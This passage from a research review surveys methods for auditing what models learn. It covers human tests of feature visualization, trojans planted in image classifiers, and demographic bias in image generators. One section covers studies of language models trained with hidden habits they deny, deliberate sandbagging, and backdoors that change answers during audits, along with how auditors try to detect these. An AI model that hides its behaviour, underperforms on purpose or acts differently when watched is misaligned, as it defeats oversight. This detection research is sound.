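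Görgün and colleagues then compared their own method, VITAL, with MACO and the standard recipe in a similar test with 42 people. For units inside a ResNet-50, people were right 95.2% of the time with VITAL, 88.9% with MACO and 87.3% with the standard recipe. These percentages are consistent with 126 answers per method, in which case VITAL would have led MACO by eight answers. The test covered only nine of these units, so the ranking could easily change with others.

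In a separate study, 58 people rated pictures and described them in their own words. VITAL's pictures got higher ratings, and people's descriptions of them were closer to the name of the class. This is good evidence that the pictures are easier to recognize, but naming the class correctly is different from predicting what the network will do.

Görgün and colleagues report no scores for real photographs either. That comparison would be especially relevant to VITAL, because visualizing a unit inside the network with VITAL requires the patches of real photographs that activate the unit most. Anyone using VITAL this way therefore already has photographs they could show people instead. VITAL's 95% can't be compared with the 92% for photographs in 2020, because the tasks, networks and units were all different. Photographs therefore still have an advantage over the standard recipe when people choose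 between whole photographs, but this advantage has not been tested against MACO and VITAL.

The 2026 experiment by Colin and colleagues doesn't settle whether prototypes help, because for each feature, participants saw a MACO picture, nine photographs and maps of where the feature was active, all together. They then had to click on the place in a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active, or describe the feature in words. Neither task let them find the answer by eliminating a wrong option. The features came from sparse autoencoders trained on six vision transformers, and 377 people passed the checks. On a scale where 50 is chance, the median clicking score was 86 for a transformer trained on labeled pictures and between 71 and 80 for four newer general-purpose models of about the same size.

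People's confidence was a poor guide to these scores. They were most confident about features from DINOv2, the model with the lowest clicking score.

### Software in place of participants

Such experiments are expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated in 2023 that testing every unit in Inception v1 would cost about $25,000. A year later, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, handed the task to a program that measures how similar two pictures would look to a person. For each question it calculates

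lead = (A₊ − A₋) − (B₊ − B₋)

where A is the photograph that activates the unit more and B the one that activates it less. The plus sign stands for a photograph's average similarity to the strongly activating pictures, and the minus sign for its average similarity to the weakly activating ones. If A scores 0.6 and 0.3 while B scores 0.35 and 0.4, the lead is 0.3 + 0.05, or 0.35. The program converts the lead into a probability of choosing correctly, which is above 50% whenever the lead is positive, and averages this over 20 questions per unit.

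The result correlates with human scores at 0.80 across units, close to the expected maximum of 0.82 given the noise in the human data. The researchers also used the program to select the untested units in two networks that it predicted would be easiest and hardest. When 236 new participants took the test, they did best on the units predicted to be easy and worst on those predicted to be hard.

Without needing human participants, Zimmermann and colleagues could score the interpretability of more than 70 million units in 835 networks. Inception v1 scored highest. More accurate networks tended to score lower, with a correlation of about −0.5. This trend had not been clear when they compared only nine networks using photographs.

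The program shares the weaknesses of the task it copies. The term B₋ directly rewards elimination, because the lead grows when the wrong photograph resembles the weakly activating ones. Even an untrained network scores above chance, apparently because many of its units respond to color, which is easy to match. A high score therefore means that a unit's pictures look alike, whether or not the unit does anything useful. The main analysis also used real photographs as references, so it provides little evidence about prototypes.

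*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) presents another automated approach, which calculates how clearly a unit's example pictures share a theme. Its measures often outperformed the participants in the accompanying user studies. That makes them attractive for sorting units, but a program that detects patterns people miss will overestimate how much people can learn from the pictures.

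### Ordinary pictures and rare ones

One objection to all these comparisons is that they favor photographs, because the questions are also about photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want explanations of how a network handles natural pictures. They add that supporters of visualization had considered it a strength that the method isn't limited to natural pictures, because this should show more precisely what a unit responds to. If so, visualizations should have helped people with natural pictures too.

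The reply is convincing for an auditor who has a large collection of holiday photographs and wants to know how a classifier will treat photographs like them. Finding the photographs that activate a unit most takes less computation than optimizing a picture, and it worked at least as well in every experiment that compared the two.

But auditors usually synthesize prototypes to find inputs that their collection lacks. Suppose that a unit also responds to something that appears in one photograph out of ten million. The chance that ImageNet's 1.28 million training pictures include an example is about 12%, and participants would see it only if it were among the nine pictures that activate the unit most strongly. A visualization might reveal the rare feature, but that would not improve participants' scores in these experiments, because the questions come from the same collection and would almost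 never involve the feature. To measure this benefit, researchers have to know in advance about a rare input that matters, for instance because they planted it themselves.

MACO and VITAL both make prototypes look more like photographs. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that this may hide spurious features. A method could therefore do better in these experiments while becoming worse at revealing the flaws that an auditor can't find by looking through photographs.

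## Whether prototypes expose a flaw planted on purpose

Researchers who plant a trojan know what a prototype should reveal, because they chose the trigger and the output. Nobody knew this about the network behind the dumbbell pictures, so nobody could say whether the arms were a real finding. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 trojans in an image classifier and measured how often synthesized pictures helped people identify the triggers. Such a test can also show whether synthesized pictures reveal features that a collection of photographs lacks.

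### Twelve trojans in one classifier

Casper and colleagues briefly retrained a ResNet-50 classifier on ImageNet after altering or relabeling a small share of the pictures. They planted twelve trojans, four of each of three types.

| Type | Trigger | Example | Pictures with the trigger that get the planted label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | A small image pasted into the picture | A smiley emoji leads to "bullfrog" | 92–98% |
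| Style | A texture applied to the whole picture | Elephant skin leads to "ice cream" | 82–100% |
| Natural feature | An object already in the photograph | A fork leads to "cicada" | 31–43% |

For the fork trojan, Casper and colleagues took photographs that contained a fork, about one in 1,500 of the training set, and relabeled them "cicada". That is about 850 photographs, and an average ImageNet class has about 1,300, so roughly 40% of the pictures labeled "cicada" during the retraining would have shown forks. They consider this the most realistic type of trojan because ordinary networks learn to associate forks with food in much the same way.

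Even so, the network labeled only 31% of photographs containing forks as "cicada". Someone who saw a fork in a prototype and predicted "cicada" for every photograph with a fork would be wrong more than two thirds of the time. The benchmark tests only whether people can find the trigger, which is a weaker standard than fidelity.

### Which pictures gave the trigger away

Casper and colleagues tested seven existing methods and two new ones. Four of the seven were forms of feature visualization. Each maximized either the logit of the planted class or the activation of the neurons inside the network that most affected it, and represented the picture with either the standard Fourier parameterization or a small network that calculates each pixel's color from its position.

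The other methods searched for something that changes the label of an existing picture. TABOR is an earlier technique for reconstructing small triggers. Adversarial patches are small images, optimized pixel by pixel, that make the network more likely to assign the planted class to any picture they are pasted into. "Robust feature-level adversaries" are similar patches, but they are found using an image generator. The first new method retrains the generator to produce many such patches. The second, SNAFUE, starts from synthesized patches and searches about 265,000 natural ones for those that affect the network similarly.

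Each method supplied its ten best pictures for every trojan. A different group of 100 people saw each method's pictures and tried to pick the trigger from eight options. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The table shows the groups' average scores over the four trojans of each type.

| Method | Patch | Style | Natural feature | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visualization of inner neurons, Fourier | 11% | 18% | 7% | 12% |
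| Visualization of the class, Fourier | 12% | 13% | 11% | 12% |
| TABOR | 20% | 27% | 9% | 18% |
| Visualization of inner neurons, small network | 29% | 10% | 33% | 24% |
| Adversarial patch | 48% | 18% | 25% | 30% |
| Visualization of the class, small network | 62% | 6% | 45% | 37% |
| SNAFUE (new) | 29% | 10% | 77% | 39% |
| Retrained generator (new) | 42% | 13% | 71% | 42% |
| Patch search through a generator | 51% | 12% | 80% | 47% |
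| Pictures from all nine methods | 58% | 8% | 81% | 49% |

With the standard form of feature visualization, people did no better than guessing and scored 35 points below the best method. The generator probably accounts for only part of that gap. Visualizing the class with the small network instead of the Fourier parameterization raised the score from 12% to 37%. For patches, searching through a generator instead of pixel by pixel raised the score from 30% to 47%.

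Results for individual trojans varied widely. For the fork, 98% of people chose the right answer with patches from the generator search, but only 1% did with patches from the retrained generator. Guessing would have been right about 12% of the time, so the second set of patches must have pointed to a wrong answer, and would probably have misled an auditor who had only those.

Every method failed to find the style trojans, although their triggers were among the most reliable. Natural-feature trojans had the least reliable triggers but were the easiest to find with the best methods. So a flaw with a reliable trigger isn't necessarily easy to find. This difference may be partly because a patch can depict an object such as a fork, while a style changes the whole picture. The answer options may also have contributed, because they were words such as "fork" for natural features but pictures for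 patches and styles.

The test was easier than a real audit in two ways. The methods were given the planted class, whereas an auditor might have to search all 1,000 classes, and the right answer was always among the options participants saw. Casper and colleagues also tried 16 attribution methods, which highlight the parts of a picture that affect its label. Even on pictures containing the planted patches, only one method consistently located the patches better than a simple edge detector.

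### A competition on the same network

In September 2023, the researchers invited others to beat the 49% and to identify four other natural feature trojans whose triggers they had kept secret. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes the entries, and MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* gives their ranking.

| Entry | Rank on the 12 trojans | Secret triggers found |
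|---|---|---|
| Yun and others: a retrained patch generator | 1 (new record) | 4 of 4 |
| Moore and others: patches redrawn by a diffusion model | 2 | 3 of 4 |
| Nicolson: a ranked list of words | 3 | 4 of 4 |
| Tagade and Rumbelow: Prototype Generation | 4 | 3 of 4 |
| SNAFUE | Not ranked | 1 of 4 |

The second task was harder in one respect, because entrants had no list of options. But the entrants were specialists who could use any method, so their guesses reflect their judgment as well as their tools.

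Tagade and Rumbelow's entry is the most direct test of prototypes. They found that maximizing the logit tended to hide the trojans behind stronger features that the network had learned from ordinary training, so a prototype of "cicada" mostly shows a cicada. The problem was still visible after they changed the objective and rewarded variety among the pictures. Their method nevertheless led them to the spoon, the carrot and the chair, but they mistook the potted plant for a Christmas tree.

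The two highest-ranked entries addressed this problem by penalizing patches that resembled the planted class, so the search had to find something other than a cicada that the network labels "cicada". This is useful for debugging, but the resulting patches are deliberately unlike a typical member of the class.

Both entries that found all four secret triggers compared the trojaned network with a clean one. One of them, Nicolson's, ranked words by how much more the concept each word named affected the trojaned network than an ordinary ImageNet network, and it produced no pictures. An auditor looking for a flaw from ordinary training may have no clean network to compare against, because other networks trained on the same photographs could have the same flaw.

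Casper and colleagues conclude that people can now find patch and natural feature trojans using several methods, but that style trojans "remain elusive". Later work on images has partly shifted to detecting which networks contain trojans. *DISTIL* (2025) reconstructs triggers with a diffusion model guided by the classifier, and its main test is whether these triggers distinguish trojaned networks from clean ones. A method could pass that test even if no person could recognize the triggers.

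### Language models with hidden quirks

For language models, the planted flaw is often a habit that the model denies having. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 such habits. For example, one version subtly favors Russia's geopolitical interests, and another gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback.

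The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and could always chat with the model. At the end of each investigation, it made ten guesses about the habit and succeeded if another model judged any of them correct.

Two of the tools come close to asking the model for examples. With text completion, the model continues raw text outside the chat format. With user sampling, it writes the user's next message instead of a reply. A third tool, prefilling, supplies the first words of the model's reply. The agent could write the prompts for these tools itself or have a helper model generate a varied set.

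| Tools | Habit identified |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| One of the three tools, agent's own prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Prefilling with a helper model | 51.6% |
| User sampling with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Text completion with a helper model | 58.0% |

Samples can therefore expose a hidden habit, but only if an auditor collects enough varied ones. The agent often didn't do this on its own, and it never used text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. User sampling worked especially well on the model that flatters Anthropic researchers. When asked to write users' messages, the model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. This led the agent to compare how the model treated people from different companies, and the agent identified the habit in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two versions of the model. It rarely identified the habit with chat alone.

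Tools that look inside the model did worse overall than the three that used a helper. On the group of models that was easiest to audit, five such tools averaged 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. Sparse autoencoders helped little in general.

The results behind these averages vary widely between models. To plant the habits, Sheshadri and colleagues trained some models on documents that describe a habit and others on conversations that demonstrate it. They then used one of two methods to train each model not to confess. Text completion with a helper identified 83–87% of the habits in models trained on documents. In models trained on conversations and then trained not to confess with the stronger method, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

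The likely reason is that a model trained on documents about its habit tends to write similar documents when it continues raw text. These samples are good evidence of what was in the training data. But the training data might not describe a habit that arises by accident, so 58% could be far too high for those habits.

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, found a similar ranking with simpler secrets. They trained models to know a secret word, an encoded instruction or the user's gender, and to deny knowing it. Prefilling and user sampling helped an AI auditor most, and methods that read the model's internal activity helped less. However, the auditor knew what kind of secret to look for, which made its task much easier than finding out whether anything was wrong with a model.

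In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), sampling did not help a team tell which models were deliberately underperforming on tests. In a trial round, the team let the models write whatever they liked, without success. After the game, the researchers had models predict how a user would react to their test answers. They expected underperforming models to predict more suspicion, but ordinary models predicted about as much.

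### Searching for a trigger

Some planted habits appear only after a trigger, as in image classifiers, and optimized prompts have a poor record of recovering these triggers. Graham and colleagues' searches seldom or never recovered the passwords they tested. They also tested a model that gives wrong answers when a system log indicates an audit, and EPO never produced a prompt that resembled the real triggers. Another model returns a hostile message when given news headlines from after its training period. EPO's prompts for that model mentioned some relevant topics, such as the war in Ukraine, but scored only 1.1 out of 10 for resemblance to real headlines.

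The search did much better when Graham and colleagues trained a detector for the audit trigger on the model's internal activity and looked for prompts that maximized the detector's output. Those prompts caused wrong answers nearly every time. But training the detector required examples of the trigger, which an auditor still looking for it doesn't have. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* tried to reconstruct triggers from a model's internal activity without any examples. It succeeded on toy models but failed in more realistic settings.

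An alternative is to sample from the model and look for traces of its training. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found that models with planted triggers tend to memorize the examples used to plant them. Their scanner extracts these examples and checks which phrases produce the internal patterns typical of a trigger. AI News reports that the scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that, on models that write insecure code after a trigger, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most but not all of six cases. According to the same paper, the scanner may miss triggers that vary or depend on context.

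*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model with such a trigger, which reacts to people who sound obsessed with Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model wrote freely, only one was related to Harry Potter. It was a question about the title of the fourth book, and it would not have set off the behavior. This is evidence against relying on free samples alone, but weaker evidence against the scanner, which does more than sample and is mainly meant for fixed phrases.

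It can also be unclear what counts as the right answer. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) finds that words other than the planted trigger also elicit the harmful responses. Some of Graham and colleagues' prompts also produced the planted behavior without the trigger. It makes sense to count these prompts as failures if the goal is to recover what the researchers planted. But if the goal is to learn the model's own rule, they are correct, because researchers who know what they put into the training data still don't know everything the model learned from it.

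### Planted flaws and natural ones

Casper and colleagues warn that trojans create unusually strong associations, so finding them may be much easier than finding real flaws. Sheshadri and colleagues similarly note that their models learned their habits from narrow extra training, which may leave clearer traces than a problem that develops gradually. A method's success on planted flaws therefore probably overstates how well it would find real ones.

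Failure to expose a planted flaw is more informative than success. If a method can't reveal a texture that changes the label of nearly every picture, even when it is given the planted class, there is little reason to expect it to reveal a weaker texture cue in a class that nobody suspects. Casper and colleagues are more cautious, since 12 trojans and multiple-choice questions may not be enough to dismiss a tool.

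Failure on trojans counts most against using prototypes to find triggers that are unrelated to the class. A fork has nothing to do with cicadas, so the two compete for space in the prototype. One picture can easily show both a dumbbell and the arm holding it, so a method that misses the fork might still reveal the arm.

Casper and colleagues also used SNAFUE to look for flaws that nobody had planted in a ResNet-18. They found, for example, that pasting a cat into pictures of envelopes led the network to label them "carton", and that pasting in young children made it mistake tandem bicycles for tricycles. For each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, they tried to make the network label pictures of that class as each of the five classes it most often confused with it. In about one in five of these 5,000 attempts, the best natural patch worked on at least half of the pictures.

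Patches rarely worked between unrelated classes. When the researchers tried to make the network classify clothing as traffic-related objects such as fire engines, only one of 1,000 natural patches worked on at least half of the pictures. They suspect this reflects a limitation of SNAFUE or of pasted natural patches in general. Or the network might have few flaws of this kind. Without a list of its real flaws, nobody can tell how many SNAFUE missed.

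## What class-conditional image generators show

An auditor can find out what an image generator draws for "engineer" by generating a thousand pictures of engineers. Another thousand made with the same settings will show much the same mix of people. But the mix depends heavily on the settings, and one of them, guidance, exaggerates the features that distinguish a class from others.

### From noise to a picture

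Most of the generators that researchers have audited are diffusion models. To train one, developers mix photographs with random noise:

noisy picture = α × photograph + σ × noise, with α² + σ² = 1

When α is 1 the photograph is intact, and when α is 0 only noise is left. The network receives the noisy picture and the photograph's caption, and learns to predict the noise. To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise, has the network predict the noise, removes a little of the predicted noise, and repeats this, often 30 to 50 times. The requested class or description influences every prediction, so the same starting noise can become a dumbbell or a teapot.

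This procedure alone often gives incoherent pictures that don't match the request. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced the usual remedy. During training, developers sometimes withhold the caption, so the network also learns to predict noise in pictures of nothing in particular. At each step of generation, it predicts the noise with and without the request, and the program exaggerates the difference:

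guided prediction = prediction without the request + γ × (prediction with it − prediction without it)

If the model predicts 0.1 for a pixel without the request and 0.3 with it, a γ of 5 gives 0.1 + 5 × 0.2, or 1.1. A γ of 1 means no guidance. Ho and Salimans present γ as a way to trade variety for quality.

### The guided peak

The usual explanation is that guidance samples from a product:

q(x) = p(x | c) · p(c | x)ʷ / Z, with w = γ − 1

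Here p(x | c) is how common picture x is within class c, p(c | x) is the probability that x belongs to c, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula gives more weight to pictures that are common in the class and unlikely to belong to another class.

In the earlier example, classes A and B are equally common, with means 0 and 2, and both have variance 1. With w = 4, the logarithm of the product is −x²/2 + 4 · ln p(A | x), apart from a constant. Its slope is −x − 8 · p(B | x), which is zero at about x = −0.43. Raising the class probability to the fourth power thus moves the peak for A from 0 to about −0.43, away from B, and reduces the standard deviation from 1 to about 0.74. Maximizing p(A | x) alone would move x left without end, but the class density limits how far the peak moves. Even the hundredth power moves it only to about −1.46.

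### What guided samplers actually draw

Real samplers change the distribution more than the formula suggests, because they apply it separately at every noise level, and raising a class probability to a power before adding noise gives a different result from doing so afterward. Bradley and Nakkiran (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, calculate the difference for a class with variance 1 among inputs with variance 2, both centered on 0. With γ at 5, the formula gives a variance of 0.33, while a standard sampler that adds fresh noise at each step gives 0.22 and a standard deterministic one gives 0.06. Without guidance, the two samplers would give the same distribution.

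In *What does guidance do?*, Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues (2024) consider classes that don't overlap. Every member of a class then has a class probability of 1, so the formula changes nothing however large w is. Yet they prove that deterministic guided samples crowd toward the edge of their class that is farthest from the other class, which they describe as drifting toward "archetypes". They also prove that if the network's predictions contain any error, strong enough guidance can push samples outside the region the data occupies.

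The paper also analyzes two overlapping normal classes. Solving its equation for the example above with w = 4 gives a median sample of about −1.55, and two thirds of the samples fall between about −2.2 and −1.1. Only about 6% of A's real members are farther from B than that median. The guided samples are therefore more extreme than the formula predicts, and less varied.

Images have far more dimensions than these examples. *Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025), a theoretical paper, finds that guidance reproduces the intended distribution when there are enough dimensions, and that the overshoot and loss of variety occur in finite dimensions. But Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026) observe both effects in large pretrained image models in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*. In their mathematical model, guidance magnifies the features that distinguish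 a class, and samples concentrate around the picture the sampler would produce if it started from zeros instead of noise. They also prove that this concentration has a limit, so some variety remains.

Guided samples are also poor evidence of where a concept ends. In a simple example with two classes, *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective* (2025) shows that strong guidance pushes samples away from the decision boundary. An auditor who sees only obvious dumbbells can't tell what the generator would treat as a borderline one.

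### One model, several levels of bias

Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025), in *How I Met Your Bias*, measured how much such settings change what an audit finds. They trained diffusion models on handwritten digits in which each digit usually had its own background color, so they knew how often the two went together. The same models generated digits with their usual color less often than in the training data when guidance was weak, and more often when it was strong.

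The number of sampling steps mattered too. Roos and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion 2.1, a widely used open generator, for "A portrait photo of a lawyer". Between 94.9% and 98.7% of the pictures fit the stereotype of a male lawyer, depending on the number of steps. They suspect that with few steps, early numerical errors lead to rarer kinds of picture.

Roos and colleagues suggest that using a very large number of steps comes closest to showing what the model learned, since it solves the model's equations most exactly. But more steps don't undo guidance, which changes the equations. An auditor who wants to know what training put into a model should therefore turn guidance off as well, but should use the product's own settings to find out what customers see.

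### Audits of occupations

Most audits of image generators ask for pictures of people in various jobs and count who appears. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026) did this for four versions of Stable Diffusion, with the guidance scale γ at 7.5. It used 20 occupations, five prompts without gender words for each, such as "a photo of a {occupation}", and 20 pictures per prompt, for 8,000 pictures across the four versions. The program DeepFace labeled the apparent gender and race of each person.

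| Version | Pictures labeled as men | Shortfall of women compared with the US workforce |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 77.0% | 27.1 points |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 77.3% | 27.6 points |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 81.0% | 31.2 points |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 70.1% | 20.4 points |

On average, women make up about half of the US workforce in these 20 occupations, so images that matched the workforce would show about 50% men. Women are 48% of scientists, but 82–99% of the scientists in the images were men, depending on the version. For teachers, 74% of whom are women, version 2.1 drew women only 17% of the time. DeepFace labeled 59.1% of all the people in the images white, and this share rose from 56.7% in the oldest version to 62.0% in the newest.

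The overall skew is much too large to be due to chance. The labels are less certain, since one of the researchers checked only 50 of them (48 were right), and DeepFace ran in a mode that returns a label even when it finds no face. Gupta and Brown made every picture 512 pixels wide to treat the versions alike, but developers built the two newer versions for pictures twice as wide, which weakens the comparison between versions. Gupta and Brown also report that newer versions are more sensitive to the wording of the prompt, but with 20 pictures per prompt, chance alone would produce much of the variation they measured.

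The most surprising result is that 57.6% of the pictures for ten mostly female occupations showed men. Guidance probably doesn't explain this. If pictures of hair stylists, for example, include more women than pictures in general do, guidance should push the generator toward women.

Other generators behave differently. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) covers 75 professions and includes commercial generators such as GPT Image 1 and Imagen 4. The share of men in the pictures correlated closely with labor statistics (0.87). In professions stereotyped as male, that share was 8.5 percentage points higher than in global labor data, but the generators didn't significantly exaggerate female stereotypes. *BAFIS* (2026) finds no increase in gender bias compared with German labor statistics, though all the generators it tested strongly favored white skin.

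*Gender Disparities in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Images of Hospital Leadership* shows how much the choice of generator matters. The table gives the share of men in 100 pictures of each role.

| Role | DALL-E | Midjourney | Imagen | Real US hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | 100% | 96% | 68% | 73.2% |
| Chief financial officer | 100% | 84% | 42% | 65.2% |
| Chief nursing officer | 46% | 7% | 38% | 9.4% |

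DALL-E overstated the share of men in every role, including nursing officer, which is mostly female. Midjourney overstated it in the mostly male roles but was close to the real share for nursing officers. Imagen drew a more even mix of men and women than exists in reality for financial and nursing officers. So pictures from one generator are weak evidence about another, even when both were trained on similar photographs.

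Two audits of the same generator can get different results. In *The Digital Mirror* (2025), DALL·E 3 drew women in only 3.2% of its pictures for gender-balanced occupations, while Ideogram drew them in 48.4%. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025) finds that DALL·E 3 favored women in several of the five roles it tested. Different prompts may explain the disagreement. OpenAI's service also rewrites short prompts before passing them to DALL·E 3, so the pictures partly reflect the rewriting. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* also finds that asking for fairness in the prompt often overcorrects. With such prompts, DALL·E 3 drew only women as chief executives and software engineers.

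Image generators default to certain kinds of people even when the prompt names no occupation. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) analyzes 3,200 pictures from Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5. More than 96% of the people looked white in each model's pictures, but the two models skewed toward opposite genders.

### Blending the samples into one portrait

An auditor can combine such samples into a single prototype. In *GLEaN*, Ding, Bent and Wendell (2026) generated many portraits from Stable Diffusion XL for each of 40 prompts, such as "a doctor" or "a felon". For each prompt, they lined up the portraits by the eyes and made a composite from the median value of each pixel. A face-analysis program classified only six of the 40 composites as women. The composites for criminal and marginalized identities had darker skin than the others, while those for white-collar workers had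 lighter skin.

The median works roughly like a majority vote at each pixel. At pixels where images of men and women differ, a set with 55% men could therefore produce nearly the same composite portrait as a set with 100% men. In a study with 291 people, the portraits conveyed the biases as effectively as a table of data and took less time to view. But predicting how often the generator will show a doctor as a woman requires counting the women in the set.

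### Does the generator exaggerate its training data?

A shortfall compared with the workforce doesn't show where the problem began. The generator might be copying unbalanced training pictures, or it might be making the imbalance worse, which researchers call bias amplification. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, could compare the two because the training pictures of Stable Diffusion 1.4 are public. They made 500 pictures for each of 62 occupations and four prompts. For each occupation they calculated

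amplification = |share of women generated − 50| − |share of women in training − 50|

with shares in percent. For instance, 25% of the training pictures of engineers showed women, compared with 10% of the generated ones, so the amplification was 40 − 25, or 15 points. The average over all occupations and prompts was 12.57 points.

Most of that average came from an unfair comparison. The audit prompts contained no gender words, but about 60% of the training captions did, and people use such words more often when the gender is unexpected. Captions mentioned gender for 68% of the female mechanics but only 30% of the male ones. A picture captioned "mechanic" with no gender word is therefore more likely to show a man. Among training pictures of engineers captioned without gender words, only 10% showed women, the same share as in the generated pictures.

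Captions also contain details that prompts lack. In the training data, "president" may mean the head of a company or of a basketball team, but the generator usually drew a national leader. Seshadri and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using only training captions that resembled the prompts.

| Training captions in the comparison | Average amplification |
|---|---|
| Any that mention the occupation | 12.57 points |
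| Those without gender words | 8.66 points |
| Those worded most like the prompts | 6.76 points |
| Those worded most like the prompts, without gender words | 4.35 points |

The correction removes about two thirds of the apparent amplification, and the remainder varies by prompt. It was only 1.11 points for "A photo of the face of", which could be due to chance, but 8.72 points for "A portrait photo of".

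Seshadri and colleagues also tried the reverse and gave the generator the training captions word for word. Amplification fell to 0.68 points, partly because a caption containing "female mechanic" nearly always produces a woman. For captions without gender words, amplification was 2.05 points, which is still small, so the generator mostly reproduced the gender mix in its training data. However, their averages leave out occupations that skewed toward one gender in training and the other in the generated pictures, and a generator could make its largest changes in those cases.

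The objection applies to claims that the generator exaggerates its data. The generated pictures are just as male either way, and users do type short prompts. The objection doesn't affect comparisons with the workforce, which measure the data and the generator together. But it changes what an auditor should conclude about the concept. A generator may draw men for "mechanic" because it has learned how people write captions, including what they leave out.

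The wording of a prompt can also reverse the result. "A portrait photo of an attorney" gave mostly men, while "A photo of an attorney at work" gave mostly women. Each result is based on 500 pictures, so this is much better evidence of sensitivity to wording than Gupta and Brown's.

### Using a generator as a classifier

A generator that draws almost only men as engineers might still recognize a woman as one. Researchers can test this by using the generator itself as a classifier. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier* (2023) does this with a large generator by adding noise to a photograph, having the model predict that noise given each candidate description, and choosing the description that gives the smallest error. This is slow because the model must make many predictions for each photograph. *A Simple and Efficient Baseline for Zero-Shot Generative Classification* (2024)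 proposes a version that needs less computation.

In theory, a model can use the same knowledge to generate and classify pictures, because Bayes' rule turns the density of pictures within each class into a probability for each class. But how common a feature is within one class doesn't by itself determine how the model classifies a picture with that feature. Suppose that 10% of a generator's engineers and 50% of its teachers are women, and that blueprints are 50 times as common in its pictures of engineers. For a picture of a woman with a blueprint, her gender favors "teacher" by 5 to 1 and the blueprint favors "engineer" by 50 to 1. If the two clues are independent and the classes equally common, the model should favor "engineer" by 10 to 1. A model can therefore generate engineers who are nearly all men and still rarely make mistakes when classifying women.

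In practice, generating images and classifying them can also reveal different concepts. Guidance changes the samples but not the prediction errors used for classification, and both uses rely on imperfect estimates. Good accuracy on photographs would not show that the two uses reveal the same concept. A more direct test would be to have the model classify its own unguided samples and photographs of the kinds of people it rarely generates.

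### Running CLIP backwards

CLIP, a model from OpenAI, scores how well a picture matches a text by converting each into an embedding and measuring how closely the two embeddings align. CLIP doesn't generate pictures, but in *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?* (2024), Kazemi, Chegini and colleagues used activation maximization to get pictures from it, with the match to a prompt as the score and the usual kinds of regularizer.

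A second CLIP model classified 98 of the 100 pictures generated for "A successful student in university" as men. For a nurse in a pediatric ward, it classified all 100 as women, and for a firefighter, only one. When the prompt specified a gender, the pictures nearly always matched it.

These figures aren't comparable to the shares in the occupation audits. A search for the best match will add a man's face nearly every time if doing so raises the score even slightly, so 98 out of 100 could come from a strong or a weak preference. The second CLIP model may also share the first one's associations, and might label an ambiguous face "man" because the picture looks like a successful student.

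The search also revealed associations that researchers would be unlikely to test for. "A beautiful landscape" produced pictures that a safety filter flagged as sexual in three separate attempts. Celebrities' names also produced flagged pictures. With OpenAI's CLIP, the filter flagged an average of 66 out of 100 pictures for five famous women and 14 out of 100 for four famous men. With a CLIP model that had the same design but a different, public training set, the averages were 17 for the women and 11 for the men. The training data is therefore a likely cause of the difference, and Kazemi and colleagues infer that OpenAI's private data contained a lot of sexual material.

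They caution that these associations need not appear when people use CLIP to score existing pictures in the ordinary way. Whether the associations could carry over to an image generator depends on which half of CLIP they are in. Stable Diffusion, for example, uses CLIP's text half to read prompts but doesn't use its picture half. For the landscape prompt, the words with embeddings closest to the prompt's were harmless ones such as "scenic" and "mountains", and the offensive words appeared only near the embedding of the optimized picture. For one actress, however, sexual words were already close to the embedding of her name, so a generator that reads prompts with CLIP could inherit that association.

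## Whether a language model agrees with its own examples

To check whether a language model agrees with its own examples, an auditor asks it for an example of a concept, such as a haiku, then asks the same model in a fresh conversation whether the text is a haiku. Generator-evaluator consistency is how often the model accepts its own examples. If it often rejects them, they are poor evidence of how it will classify other texts.

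The fresh conversation matters because a language model continues text in a way that fits what came before. If the model has just written a poem in response to a request for a haiku, it is likely to answer "yes" when asked whether the poem is a haiku, whatever the poem is like. In a fresh conversation, the model receives only the poem and the question, so it has to judge from the poem alone.

Some agreement also comes from luck. A model that answered yes or no at random would accept half of its examples, so researchers rescale the result:

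corrected agreement = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If a model accepts 80 of its 100 examples, the corrected agreement is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.6. If the model chose from five options instead, chance agreement would be 0.2 and the same 80% would give 0.75.

### The model that always says yes

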